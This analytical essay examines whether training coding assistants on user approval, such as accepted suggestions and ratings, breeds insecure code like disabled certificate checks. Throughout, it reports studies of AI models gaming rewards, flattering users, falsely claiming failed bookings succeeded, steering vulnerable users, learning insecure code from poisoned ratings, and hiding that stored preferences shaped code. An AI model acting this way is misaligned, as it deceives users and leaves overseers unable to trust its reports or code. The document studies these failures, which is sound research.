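Their post doesn't give the new formula, which could matter for the orders script. To repair the script securely, Composer first has to ask where the company's certificate file is. If the penalty for asking questions is too high, training could favor turning the check off instead, which requires no answer from the user. If there is no penalty, Composer can ask questions to avoid work. The best penalty depends on the task, and a reward based on users' reactions gets it right only if users appreciate the questions that protect them.

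Copilot padded its completions with comments, which went in the opposite direction from Mozannar and colleagues' ranking. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments. The reward GitHub describes is based on its own criteria, not on whether users accepted completions. The padding therefore shows how a coding model can exploit a reward, but it isn't evidence about user approval.

Engineers could count the symptom in each case, whether broken calls, responses without edits, or comments. Some security flaws are just as easy to count. Cursor or GitHub could track how often each new version of its assistant writes `verify=False`, and a rise after training on user feedback would be an early warning. A missing server-name check is harder to count because someone first has to work out where the check should have been.

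### The case for users as judges

*The Verification Horizon* describes users as the most faithful verifiers because the person who asked for a change knows what it was for, while unit tests check only a small part of that purpose. The Qwen Team also argues that a learned reward model is a simplified copy of what users want, and that a stronger model will exploit the differences.

Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that real users expose reward hacks. In a simulated task, nothing outside the benchmark contradicts a model that cheats, but with real users each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That condition is the weak point of the argument, because although most developers want secure code, their reaction within an hour of an edit reflects only what they have noticed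 by then.

The Qwen Team has published the strongest evidence that users' reactions can make a coding model better. It used about 125,500 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at its own company. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. After the opening request, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Engineers complained when something went wrong and otherwise mostly moved on to the next request.

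The team then trained a model with a variant of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only approval or disapproval of single answers, not comparisons between two. Each span, meaning the assistant's whole response to one request, gets a score

$$r = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The score is positive if training has made the response more likely. Leaving out weighting constants, training minimises

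$$\text{positive reply:}\; -\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big) \qquad \text{negative reply:}\; -\sigma\big(-\beta(r-z)\big)$$

where $z$ is a running average of the scores, $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to $r$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising this raises $r$ for responses that engineers approved and lowers it for responses they rejected. Because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, a response whose score is already far from the average gets little further push. For responses with a neutral label, the model simply learns to imitate them.

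On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that a model solves by making the project's tests pass, this method scored 59.8%. Plain fine-tuning, which ignored the labels, scored 54.2%. Weighting approved text slightly more and rejected text slightly less raised that score by only one point. On the team's internal benchmark of software tasks, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The comparison with plain fine-tuning suggests that the gain came from the engineers' judgements and not just from more examples of code.

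The published results can't show what happened to security. The judge sorted complaints into six categories: errors in execution (56.6%), misunderstandings (21.1%), omissions, unrequested actions, inefficiency and poor communication. An engineer's complaint about a missing certificate check would probably have counted as an omission, with nothing to distinguish it from a complaint about a missing button. None of the five benchmarks measures vulnerabilities. The detailed rubric that the team used to grade the model's conduct covers matters such as deleting files without permission, but it doesn't measure vulnerabilities either.

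Under the labelling rules, the judge should label a reply neutral if the engineer goes straight on to the next task, so code doesn't earn approval just because nobody objected. Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, by contrast, gives an accepted flaw the same credit as any other accepted suggestion. But the Qwen model still learns to imitate replies labelled neutral, including any flaws the engineers overlooked.

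The judge also records whether each reaction was reasonable. Its instructions give the example of a user who approves a function that will call itself forever, after reading only the first line. The judge should label that reply positive but unreasonable, and the instructions warn against using such cases as good examples. The judge could in principle treat praise for insecure code the same way, but it receives only summaries of the assistant's tool calls, so it may never see the line that turned off a check. It rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable.

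Applied to the orders script, the written rules would probably give these labels:

| What happens | Label | What training does to the response |
|---|---|---|
| The request fails with the check on, and the developer pastes the error | Negative, unless the judge blames the developer's own set-up | Makes it less likely |
| The assistant asks for the certificate file, and the developer calls that too cumbersome | Negative | Makes it less likely |
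| `verify=False` runs, and the developer starts another task | Neutral | Imitates it |
| `verify=False` runs, and the developer says that it works now | Positive | Makes it more likely |
| `verify=False` runs, and the developer objects to it | Negative | Makes it less likely |

Training on user feedback favours the insecure repair unless enough developers object to it. Pasted errors probably contribute more to this than impatience, since execution errors make up over half of all complaints and inefficiency only 4.9%. A method that improves functional correctness could therefore make this security choice worse. Senior engineers may object to `verify=False` more often than most users would, and the net effect might even be positive for flaws they recognise. The team could check this by running a static analyser on the output of the models it has already trained.

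### Chat assistants trained to please

Companies have gone further in testing user approval as a reward for chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, that users can attach to a message. Users react this way to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This is a fair argument for the signal, since users who value the assistant have a reason to return.

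One reward model was trained on a million messages to predict whether users would give a chatbot's reply a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A reward model can therefore predict approval very well and still miss a quality that users would say they care about.

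Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward received. All three also had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

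The 28% gain came from the version with the most weight on hearts, which raised them from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. The trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The last version also learned to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on this harmless correlation made the model use the word four times as often.

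The effect on refusals is closer to the problem with secure code. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, so the reward model tended to give valid refusals lower scores. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this barely reduced the bias, so they decided to rely on the safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came without a loss of helpfulness or safety, but the paper's results contradict this.

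A coding assistant's answer that requires a certificate file is similarly right but unwelcome. Meta's experience suggests that adding a second reward may not protect against this if its weight is too low. But users give hearts mostly in reaction to tone, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Developers have stronger reasons to care whether an answer is good. Han and colleagues also prevented a bias toward longer or shorter answers. They made sure that length had little effect on their reward model's scores, and the trained chatbot's answers stayed about the same length.

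OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had found such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

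Besides user ratings, the update included new work on memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to a bad release, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

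The failure of the release process is at least as relevant to coding assistants. OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. When a company trains a model on approval and then uses approval to test it, the test misses the same flaws as the training. GitHub's A/B tests would likewise miss any flaw that developers don't notice.

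OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because sycophancy is easy to see in a conversation. It finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. If a coding model turned off certificate checks more often, most users would see no problem to report.

### Failures that users can't see

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users can't see a failure. They trained small open models with repeated rounds of KTO, using other language models to play the users and rate the answers. In one setting, the user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees only the assistant's message and tends to give a poor rating if it mentions the error.

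The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to keep asking for details as though no error had occurred. A traveller eventually finds out that there is no ticket, but by then the rating has already counted. The owner of the orders script may never find out that it accepts any server, so later complaints are even less likely to correct the model.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Similarly, if a filter for insecure code removed every example with `verify=False`, the model might learn some other way round the certificate error that the filter didn't recognise. Even where harmful answers were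 obvious and the filter removed many of them, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through, so removing the most blatant insecure code might not be enough.

The researchers also simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and treated the other 98% properly. This suggests that a minority of careful developers can protect everyone else only if the model can't tell the two groups apart. A coding model has access to much of the project it is working on, including any configuration file for a static analyser, so it might learn to take insecure shortcuts only in projects where nobody checks the code.

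The model scored no differently on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity after training on those users' feedback. A security benchmark made up of well-maintained projects might likewise miss flaws that appear only in neglected ones.

The users in this study were simulated, and the researchers designed their reactions. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held when the researchers varied those hints. No one has shown that a coding model adapts the security of its code to the developer in this way. But the study shows that an ordinary training method can produce such a strategy when the ratings reward it, even in a safety-trained model.

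### Ratings from an attacker

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that directly measured insecure code. It simulated a malicious user who could influence the model only by using it and rating its answers, and who deliberately rewarded insecure code. The malicious ratings made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples for a model with seven billion parameters, and the rest came from a general collection of chat feedback.

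The flaw was the one in the orders script, a web request with the certificate check turned off. After training, the model included it in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a company that tested only general ability would not have noticed the problem.

This result shows that ratings can teach a model to write insecure code. The main experiments used KTO, the method behind the Qwen Team's gains in fixing bugs, so the same method can pass on bad judgement as well as developers' good judgement. The model also applied what it had learned to ordinary requests, outside the artificial situations in which the attacker had given the ratings.

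The experiment doesn't show that ordinary users teach models the same thing. The attacker always favoured the insecure version, while ordinary developers might accept it only slightly more often than the secure one, equally often, or less often. The attacker also concentrated on a single flaw, whereas ordinary feedback covers thousands of unrelated matters and doesn't address most flaws. Finally, the harmless feedback in the experiment was general chat data, which probably contained few ratings for or against certificate checks. In a real coding assistant's logs, many developers would also accept code that leaves the check on, which would push the model back towards secure code.

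## Can the bias be corrected from logged data?

When users accept code with the security check on, this helps counteract the bias, but how much it helps depends partly on how often the assistant offers such code. Counterfactual correction methods adjust for this by using a log of what the system showed users to estimate how they would have reacted to code it didn't show.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests like the one for the orders script. It shows the secure variant, with the path to the certificate, 100 times, and developers accept it 30 times. It shows `verify=False` 900 times, and developers accept it 324 times. Fine-tuning a model on the accepted suggestions would give it almost 11 insecure examples for every secure one. Most of that imbalance arises because the assistant showed the insecure variant nine times as often.

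### Weighting by the chance of display

A suggestion's propensity is the probability that the system would show it in a given situation. Here the propensities are 0.1 for the secure variant and 0.9 for the insecure one. Inverse propensity weighting divides each accept by the propensity, so a secure accept counts as ten and an insecure accept as about 1.1:

$$\text{secure: } \frac{30/0.1}{1000} = 30\% \qquad \text{insecure: } \frac{324/0.9}{1000} = 36\%$$

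These figures estimate how often developers would accept each variant if the assistant always showed it. This removes the display bias, but the insecure variant still has the higher acceptance rate because acceptance does not measure security.

In this case the company could simply have divided accepts by displays. Weighting becomes necessary when the assistant's choice depends on the project, as in the earlier case where it mostly offers the secure variant to projects that already contain the certificate file. The numbers might be:

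| Requests | Secure shown | Secure accepted | Insecure shown | Insecure accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in projects with the file | 400 | 200 | 100 | 36 |
| 500 in projects without it | 50 | 5 | 450 | 162 |

Developers accepted 46% of the secure suggestions they saw and 36% of the insecure ones, so they seem to prefer secure code. With weights based on each project's own propensities, the rates are again 30% for secure suggestions and 36% for insecure ones. In this example, correcting the bias reveals a preference for insecure code, and training on the corrected rates would make the assistant less secure.

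Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) brought this kind of weighting to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases nobody observes what the alternative would have done. To test the method, they took film data in which they knew every rating and gave the method a biased sample of about 5% of the ratings. One set of predictions had a true average error of 0.102, and a better set had 0.026. The unweighted estimates of these errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked better. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026.

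The same idea can evaluate a model that no user has tried. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, give the general formula, written here for rewards instead of losses:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

In situation $x_i$ the old model showed suggestion $y_i$ with propensity $p_i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the developer accepted it and 0 otherwise. The new model $\pi$ would make the same suggestion with probability $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. For a model that shows each variant half the time, the formula predicts an acceptance rate of 33%.

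The estimate is unbiased only under several assumptions:

- The old model had some chance of showing everything the new model might show.
- The recorded propensities are correct. A company that controls the display can log them, but it has to estimate them if users decide what they see or rate.
- Nothing unrecorded affects both what the assistant shows and how developers react.
- The recorded reaction measures what the company wants to know.

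The last assumption fails for security. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applies weighting to search results. In the basic model, a user clicks on a result exactly when they have examined it and it is relevant. Users examine lower results less often, so each click on one gets a larger weight. The researchers estimate the weights from a small experiment that moves random results to the top, and the method improved a working search engine.

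Weighting accepted suggestions correctly doesn't make them reliable evidence of security, because a developer can examine `verify=False`, accept it and be wrong about whether it is safe. In search, a click on an examined result is reasonable evidence of relevance, because the person searching is the best judge of what they were looking for.

### Less noise, and a bias towards the familiar

Weighted estimates can be very noisy. With 1,000 requests, the standard error of the secure variant's estimated 30% acceptance rate is about 5.4 percentage points, because the estimate rests on 30 accepts that each count as ten. Part of this noise comes from chance variation in how often the assistant shows the secure variant. If the assistant showed it 110 times instead of the expected 100 and developers accepted it 33 times, the formula would give 33%, even though developers still accepted it 30% of the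 times they saw it.

The self-normalised estimator removes this error by dividing by the total weight instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{SN}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

It gives 30% in both cases and reduces the standard error to about 4.6 points. Even so, the six-point gap between the variants has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points, so this log isn't enough to determine which one developers prefer.

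In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), Swaminathan and Joachims also show why the plain formula is dangerous for training. They describe a task with $k$ possible outputs, in which the right output earns a reward of 2 and any other earns 1. If no input occurs twice in the log, a model that repeats the logged outputs gets an estimated value of at least $k$, however bad those outputs were. With a thousand possible outputs, its estimated value is at least 1,000, although no model's true value can exceed 2. The self-normalised estimate stays between the lowest and highest rewards in the log. It has a small bias, which vanishes as the log grows. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues for correcting the plain estimate by adding a term to it instead of dividing it.

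A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a model that predicts users' reactions. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use this form for a new model that always makes the same suggestion in a given situation:

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i)=y_i\}}{\hat p_i}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\right]$$

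Here $\hat r$ is the predicted acceptance, $\hat p_i$ is the estimated propensity, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the new model would have made the logged suggestion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predicted acceptance of the secure variant is 25%, and the company estimates the variant's propensity at 12.5% when it is really 10%. Prediction alone gives 25%, and weighting alone gives 24%. The doubly robust estimate starts from 25% and adds a correction based on the 100 displays, which produced 30 accepts instead of the predicted 25. Each of the five extra accepts has a weight of 1/0.125 = 8, so the correction adds four points and the estimate is 29%.

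The combined method's remaining bias is the product of the errors in its predictions and its propensities, so it disappears if either is right. In Dudík and colleagues' tests on classification tasks, the method was also less noisy than weighting. But both of its parts estimate acceptance, so if developers prefer `verify=False`, it will measure that preference more accurately.

For training a new model on old logs, Swaminathan and Joachims propose counterfactual risk minimisation. It looks for a model with a high estimated reward and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

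$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \left\{ \hat V^M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}} \right\}$$

Here $M$ is the maximum weight, $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the variance of the weighted rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The assumptions are the same as for weighting, except that capping the weights introduces some bias in exchange for less noise.

Both the cap and the penalty favour suggestions that the old model often made. The paper's rule of thumb sets $M$ to the largest propensity divided by the smallest, which is 9 here. That lowers the secure variant's estimate from 30% to 27% and leaves the insecure one at 36%. If developers instead preferred the secure variant and accepted it 38% of the time, a penalty of one standard error would reduce its score to 32% and the insecure variant's to 34%, even without the cap. The method would choose `verify=False`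 until the company had more data. This caution helps a company avoid releasing a poorly tested model, but it can also preserve a flaw from pretraining.

### Correcting logs of generated text

Some recent uses of these methods with language models limit the system to a few choices. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses people's reactions to earlier prompts to learn which prompt to give a model. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coach's choice of tool and style of reply. It also estimates how likely users are to leave a rating and gives more weight to ratings from situations where they seldom do. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) and *OTROPE* (2026) apply robust estimation to language models more generally.

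No published coding assistant appears to train on acceptance data corrected for propensity. The code-completion systems in the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) take their rewards from reference code, from how much retrieved context helps predict that code, or from artificial preference pairs.

Bias is much harder to correct when the logged data are whole passages of text than when they are choices between two variants. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank language model configurations using logged responses from one of them, with 4,961 prompts and GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. Self-normalised weighting ordered pairs of configurations correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. When they generated fresh responses from each configuration and scored them with a cheaper judge calibrated to GPT-5, accuracy averaged 94%.

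Much of the difficulty comes from long outputs, because the weight for a response is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the old model chooses each token from two equally likely options, and the new model prefers one of them by 55% to 45%. Each factor is then 1.1 or 0.9. For 20-token responses, the weighted log provides about as much information as a sample 82% of its size drawn directly from the new model. For 500-token responses, that figure falls to 0.7%, so 10,000 logged responses give the company about as much information as 69 drawn directly.

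Landesberg and Narayan evened out the weights until this measure rose above 80%, but ranking accuracy reached only 47%. The remaining problem was that only 19% to 49% of the logged model's responses were of the kinds the other models typically wrote, and reweighting can't supply the missing ones.

They also found that a language model's propensities can be unreliable. For an exact copy of the logged model, every weight should be one, but when they recomputed the probabilities, the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the nominal size. With a coding assistant, a separate filter may also decide whether a suggestion appears. The company would then have to multiply the model's probability of writing a suggestion by the filter's probability of showing it.

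Landesberg and Narayan think that weighting may still work for short outputs and very similar models. Those conditions fit a completion tool better than an agent that edits dozens of files. A company could also use a static analyser to group suggestions by whether they turn off the certificate check, which would reduce the problem to two variants again. This works only for flaws the company already knows how to recognise.

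If the old model never shows the secure variant, its propensity is zero and the log contains nothing to reweight. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that even unlimited data can't guarantee a good result then. The company could randomise more, but *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that how it does so matters. In one simulation with 1,000 records, choosing each option with equal probability often produced estimates close to zero or one. Randomising also means sometimes showing developers code that the company knows is insecure, which would be hard to justify just to better estimate its popularity.

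### Measuring the missing outcome

Correcting logged data can recover a hidden preference if users' behaviour depends on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy a response only if they like it and are inclined to copy that sort of response. A response that nobody copies could therefore be bad, or a good conversational answer that nobody needs to paste anywhere. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates preference and inclination together.

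On simulated feedback, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in preferences in a safety dataset, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied response as disliked. Plain inverse propensity weighting reached 59% on the same dataset, but on another it did worse than no correction. Training a language model on ImplicitRM's rewards also improved the model's scores on safety tests.

That is only limited evidence that correcting feedback can make a model safer, because the simulated users' hidden preference in the safety dataset came from labels for the severity of harm. These users copied only responses that the labels counted as acceptable, so their copies contained information about safety. A developer who doesn't notice a missing certificate check provides no such information.

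For security, the company needs a separate measurement, and it can get one by having experts check a sample of code. Suppose a static analyser flags 8% of 10,000 accepted suggestions. The company draws another 500 accepted suggestions at random and has both the analyser and security experts examine them. The analyser flags 7% of this sample, and the experts find flaws in 12%. The analyser's figure is therefore about five points too low, and the corrected estimate is

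$$8\% + (12\% - 7\%) = 13\%$$

This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Its 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Here $n$ is 500 and $N$ is 10,000. The first variance measures how much the disagreement between the analyser and the experts varies from one suggestion to the next, and the second measures how much the analyser's own verdicts vary. The percentages in the example don't determine the first variance, which also depends on how many of the analyser's 35 flags in the sample the experts confirm. The estimate is 13% plus or minus 2.0 points if they confirm all 35, and plus or minus 3.8 points if they confirm none.

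The experts' labels alone would give 12%, plus or minus 2.8 points. The analyser therefore improves the estimate only if the experts confirm at least 22 of its 35 flags. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get, so the result is almost never worse than using the experts alone. With the weight set to one half, the estimate here would be 12.5%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed weight, the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

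None of these methods corrects the experts' mistakes. If they overlook a quarter of the flaws, the true rate in the sample is 16% and the corrected estimate should have been 17%. The margin of error doesn't widen to allow for this. The company also shouldn't tune the analyser on the same 500 suggestions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on housing data that reusing training data this way made the margins too narrow.

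An audit of accepted suggestions measures how much insecure code developers accept, but the experts would also have to examine dismissed suggestions to learn whether developers prefer such code. In the log of 1,000 requests, 92% of the accepted suggestions are insecure, and so are 89% of the dismissed ones. The six-point difference in acceptance produces a gap of only about two points between the two audits, so the company would need large samples to detect it.

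An audit of a new model doesn't need users' reactions, because whether a suggestion turns off the certificate check doesn't depend on who accepts it. The company can have the new model write code for a set of requests and examine the results, which avoids the problem of outputs that nobody has seen. Landesberg and Narayan recommend the same approach for language models in general, because generating text is cheap and judging it well is expensive. The company still needs realistic requests, which it can take from its logs.

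### People and harms missing from the log

Weighting can't easily correct for developers who opt out of training. If a company knew that Python users opted out more often, it could give the remaining Python users more weight, but people who opt out may also be more careful about security than others who look the same in the records. Song and colleagues found that when missing data depends on the missing values themselves, every method they tested is biased, including using trusted labels alone. Weighting also can't correct for groups that a company excludes from training altogether, such as GitHub's business customers, because their propensity (the probability of being included) is zero.

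Harm that appears months later is another kind of missing data. One response is a surrogate index, which predicts the eventual outcome from early signals:

$$f(S,X) \approx \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S,X]$$

For a coding assistant, $Y$ could be whether anyone reports a vulnerability within a year. $S$ could include analyser warnings and edits in the first week, and $X$ could describe the project. The company would fit $f$ on last year's suggestions, whose outcomes it knows, and apply $f$ to this week's.

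The prediction is right on average for a new model only if its errors on that model's outputs average out to zero. Landesberg and Narayan test this by checking a small sample of each model's outputs against the true outcome. Their test flagged a deliberately unhelpful model whose calibrated scores were too high. For one-year outcomes, the same check would take a year. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so up to 1,750 versions could come out in that time. Experts could check the code sooner, but the company would then be relying on audits again.

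Training can also stop early signals from predicting later harm. If an assistant learned to avoid only the mistakes that people look for, as Wen and colleagues' code model did, there would be fewer early signals but no fewer vulnerabilities.

A company could also correct for reports that haven't arrived yet. If a flaw has a 25% chance of being reported within three months, each flaw reported by then counts as four. This is inverse propensity weighting again, with the chance of a report in place of the chance of display. It fails for flaws that have no chance of being reported, because there are no reports to weight.

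### Why fresh data solves only the display problem

On-policy training largely removes the need for weighting because the company updates the same model that users see, so the ratio in the weighting formula is one for every suggestion. Jackson and colleagues warn that training Composer on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

The policy gradient accounts for how often the model shows each variant. In the simplest case, one adjustable number sets the odds between two variants, and an accept is worth 1 and a dismissal 0. Each accept moves that number toward the accepted variant, in proportion to the probability of the variant the developer didn't see. The 324 insecure accepts therefore have a total weight of 324 × 0.1, or 32.4, and the 30 secure accepts have a total weight of 30 × 0.9, or 27. This weighting reduces the ratio of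 insecure to secure accepts from almost 11:1 to 1.2:1, which is the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

Some gaps in the data remain. A model that never writes the secure variant gets no feedback on it, and the logs still exclude developers who opt out. A company can also introduce bias after collecting the data, as Cursor did when it discarded sessions with broken tool calls.

On-policy training does not change the labels. An accepted `verify=False` gets the same reward whether the company collected it an hour ago or a year ago. With the acceptance rates in this example, each new batch pushes the model towards the insecure variant on average, and larger batches make that push more consistent.

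## Does the problem grow as models retrain on their own effects?

Training on accepted suggestions changes what the next version of a model suggests, and developers' reactions to those suggestions can train the version after that. Over repeated rounds, a small preference for insecure code could grow, level off, or shrink.

The orders script shows how the cycle could run. The assistant suggests `verify=False`, the developer accepts it, and the line enters the company's codebase. From there it can influence later code in several ways:

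- An assistant reads the script as context for a similar request and copies the line.
- An assistant with long-term memory stores a note that this developer turns certificate checks off, and follows the note in later sessions.
- A company trains its next model on the accepted suggestion or the finished file.
- The line becomes a standard for judging new code. GitHub's training reward for completions, for instance, favours code that follows the project's style, and in a project full of `verify=False` that might include the missing check.

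When an assistant copies a flaw from its context or memory, the model's weights don't change. The flaw stays within one project or one user's account, and deleting the line or the note stops it. Training on accepted code does change the weights, so the flaw can reach every customer, and deleting the original line no longer stops it.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that feedback can also enter the test data, so a model that has learned the flaw may score well.

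### Copying from the project and from memory

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) isolates the effect of surrounding code by comparing how often an agent writes secure code in versions of a repository that differ only in the security of code related to the task. The title indicates that agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. Agents choose which files to read and which existing code to imitate, so a single insecure example could have a large effect if an agent follows it. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, editors similarly copied from recent edits, restoring a deleted password.

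In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stored notes. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok 194 security-sensitive tasks in Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript. Before each task, they told the assistant to remember that the user preferred a particular insecure pattern "for ease of debugging". They then requested the code three times in separate sessions, without repeating the preference.

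The vulnerability rate rose for every system in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. Functional correctness improved in most cases but fell in others. The table shows results for two of the languages, without and with the stored preference. Each figure averages the chance of getting at least one vulnerable (or correct) answer in one, two and three attempts.

| System and language | Vulnerable | Functionally correct |
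|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Python | 59.5% → 73.3% | 58.8% → 62.9% |
| Gemini, Python | 62.7% → 74.0% | 59.8% → 63.1% |
| Qwen, Python | 61.4% → 64.1% | 65.4% → 58.5% |
| Grok, Python | 64.0% → 68.7% | 69.2% → 65.4% |
| ChatGPT, JavaScript | 49.3% → 75.4% | 72.9% → 72.0% |
| Gemini, JavaScript | 82.6% → 88.4% | 53.6% → 59.9% |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 59.4% → 91.3% | 68.1% → 68.6% |
| Grok, JavaScript | 51.2% → 91.3% | 71.0% → 72.5% |

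Grok's JavaScript results are the most worrying in the table. Its code worked slightly more often with the insecure preference, so a user who only ran the code would have had no reason to remove the note. In Python, the preferences also led the assistants to introduce types of flaw they otherwise avoided, mostly in encryption, key management and security settings such as certificate checks.

When the preference was stored in memory, ChatGPT warned users about only 27.6% of its vulnerable Python answers, and Gemini warned them about only 15.2%. When the researchers put the same preference in the request itself, the rates rose to 67.4% and 57.5%. The assistants rarely mentioned that a stored preference had influenced the code.

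The preferences were also hard to remove. When the researchers stated a different insecure preference, ChatGPT and Gemini stored it alongside the old one. ChatGPT replaced the old entry only when told the opposite preference. Gemini kept both entries even then, though its code became about as secure as it had been without memory. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory did not weaken the effect of the insecure one.

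But Chen and colleagues inserted every preference themselves and matched it to the flaw that the task was designed to test, so the increases are probably much larger than in ordinary use. They also measured only how saved preferences affect code. A full loop would require an assistant to save such preferences from code its user had accepted. The researchers found signs that such code exists by searching GitHub for phrases like "remember" or "always use" alongside a disabled certificate check and words like "debug" or "temporary". They got about 24,300 results, which they don't treat as an estimate of how common the problem is. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini they tested date from mid-2025, and they tested Qwen and Grok in spring 2026.

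A language model that screened preferences before storage caught all 57 insecure ones it received. The researchers didn't test it on harmless preferences, so it might also block many of those.

### Feedback loops in simulated recommenders

Most of the theory about feedback loops that change the system itself comes from recommender research. Researchers can rarely experiment on a live platform, so they simulate one. The simulations differ most in their assumptions about users.

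*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) began with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked some of them, and the picks joined the data for the next round. A film's chance of being picked depended only on its place in the list. With all three algorithms tested, the recommendations concentrated on popular films and covered less of the catalogue. The recorded tastes of women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their starting point than men's.

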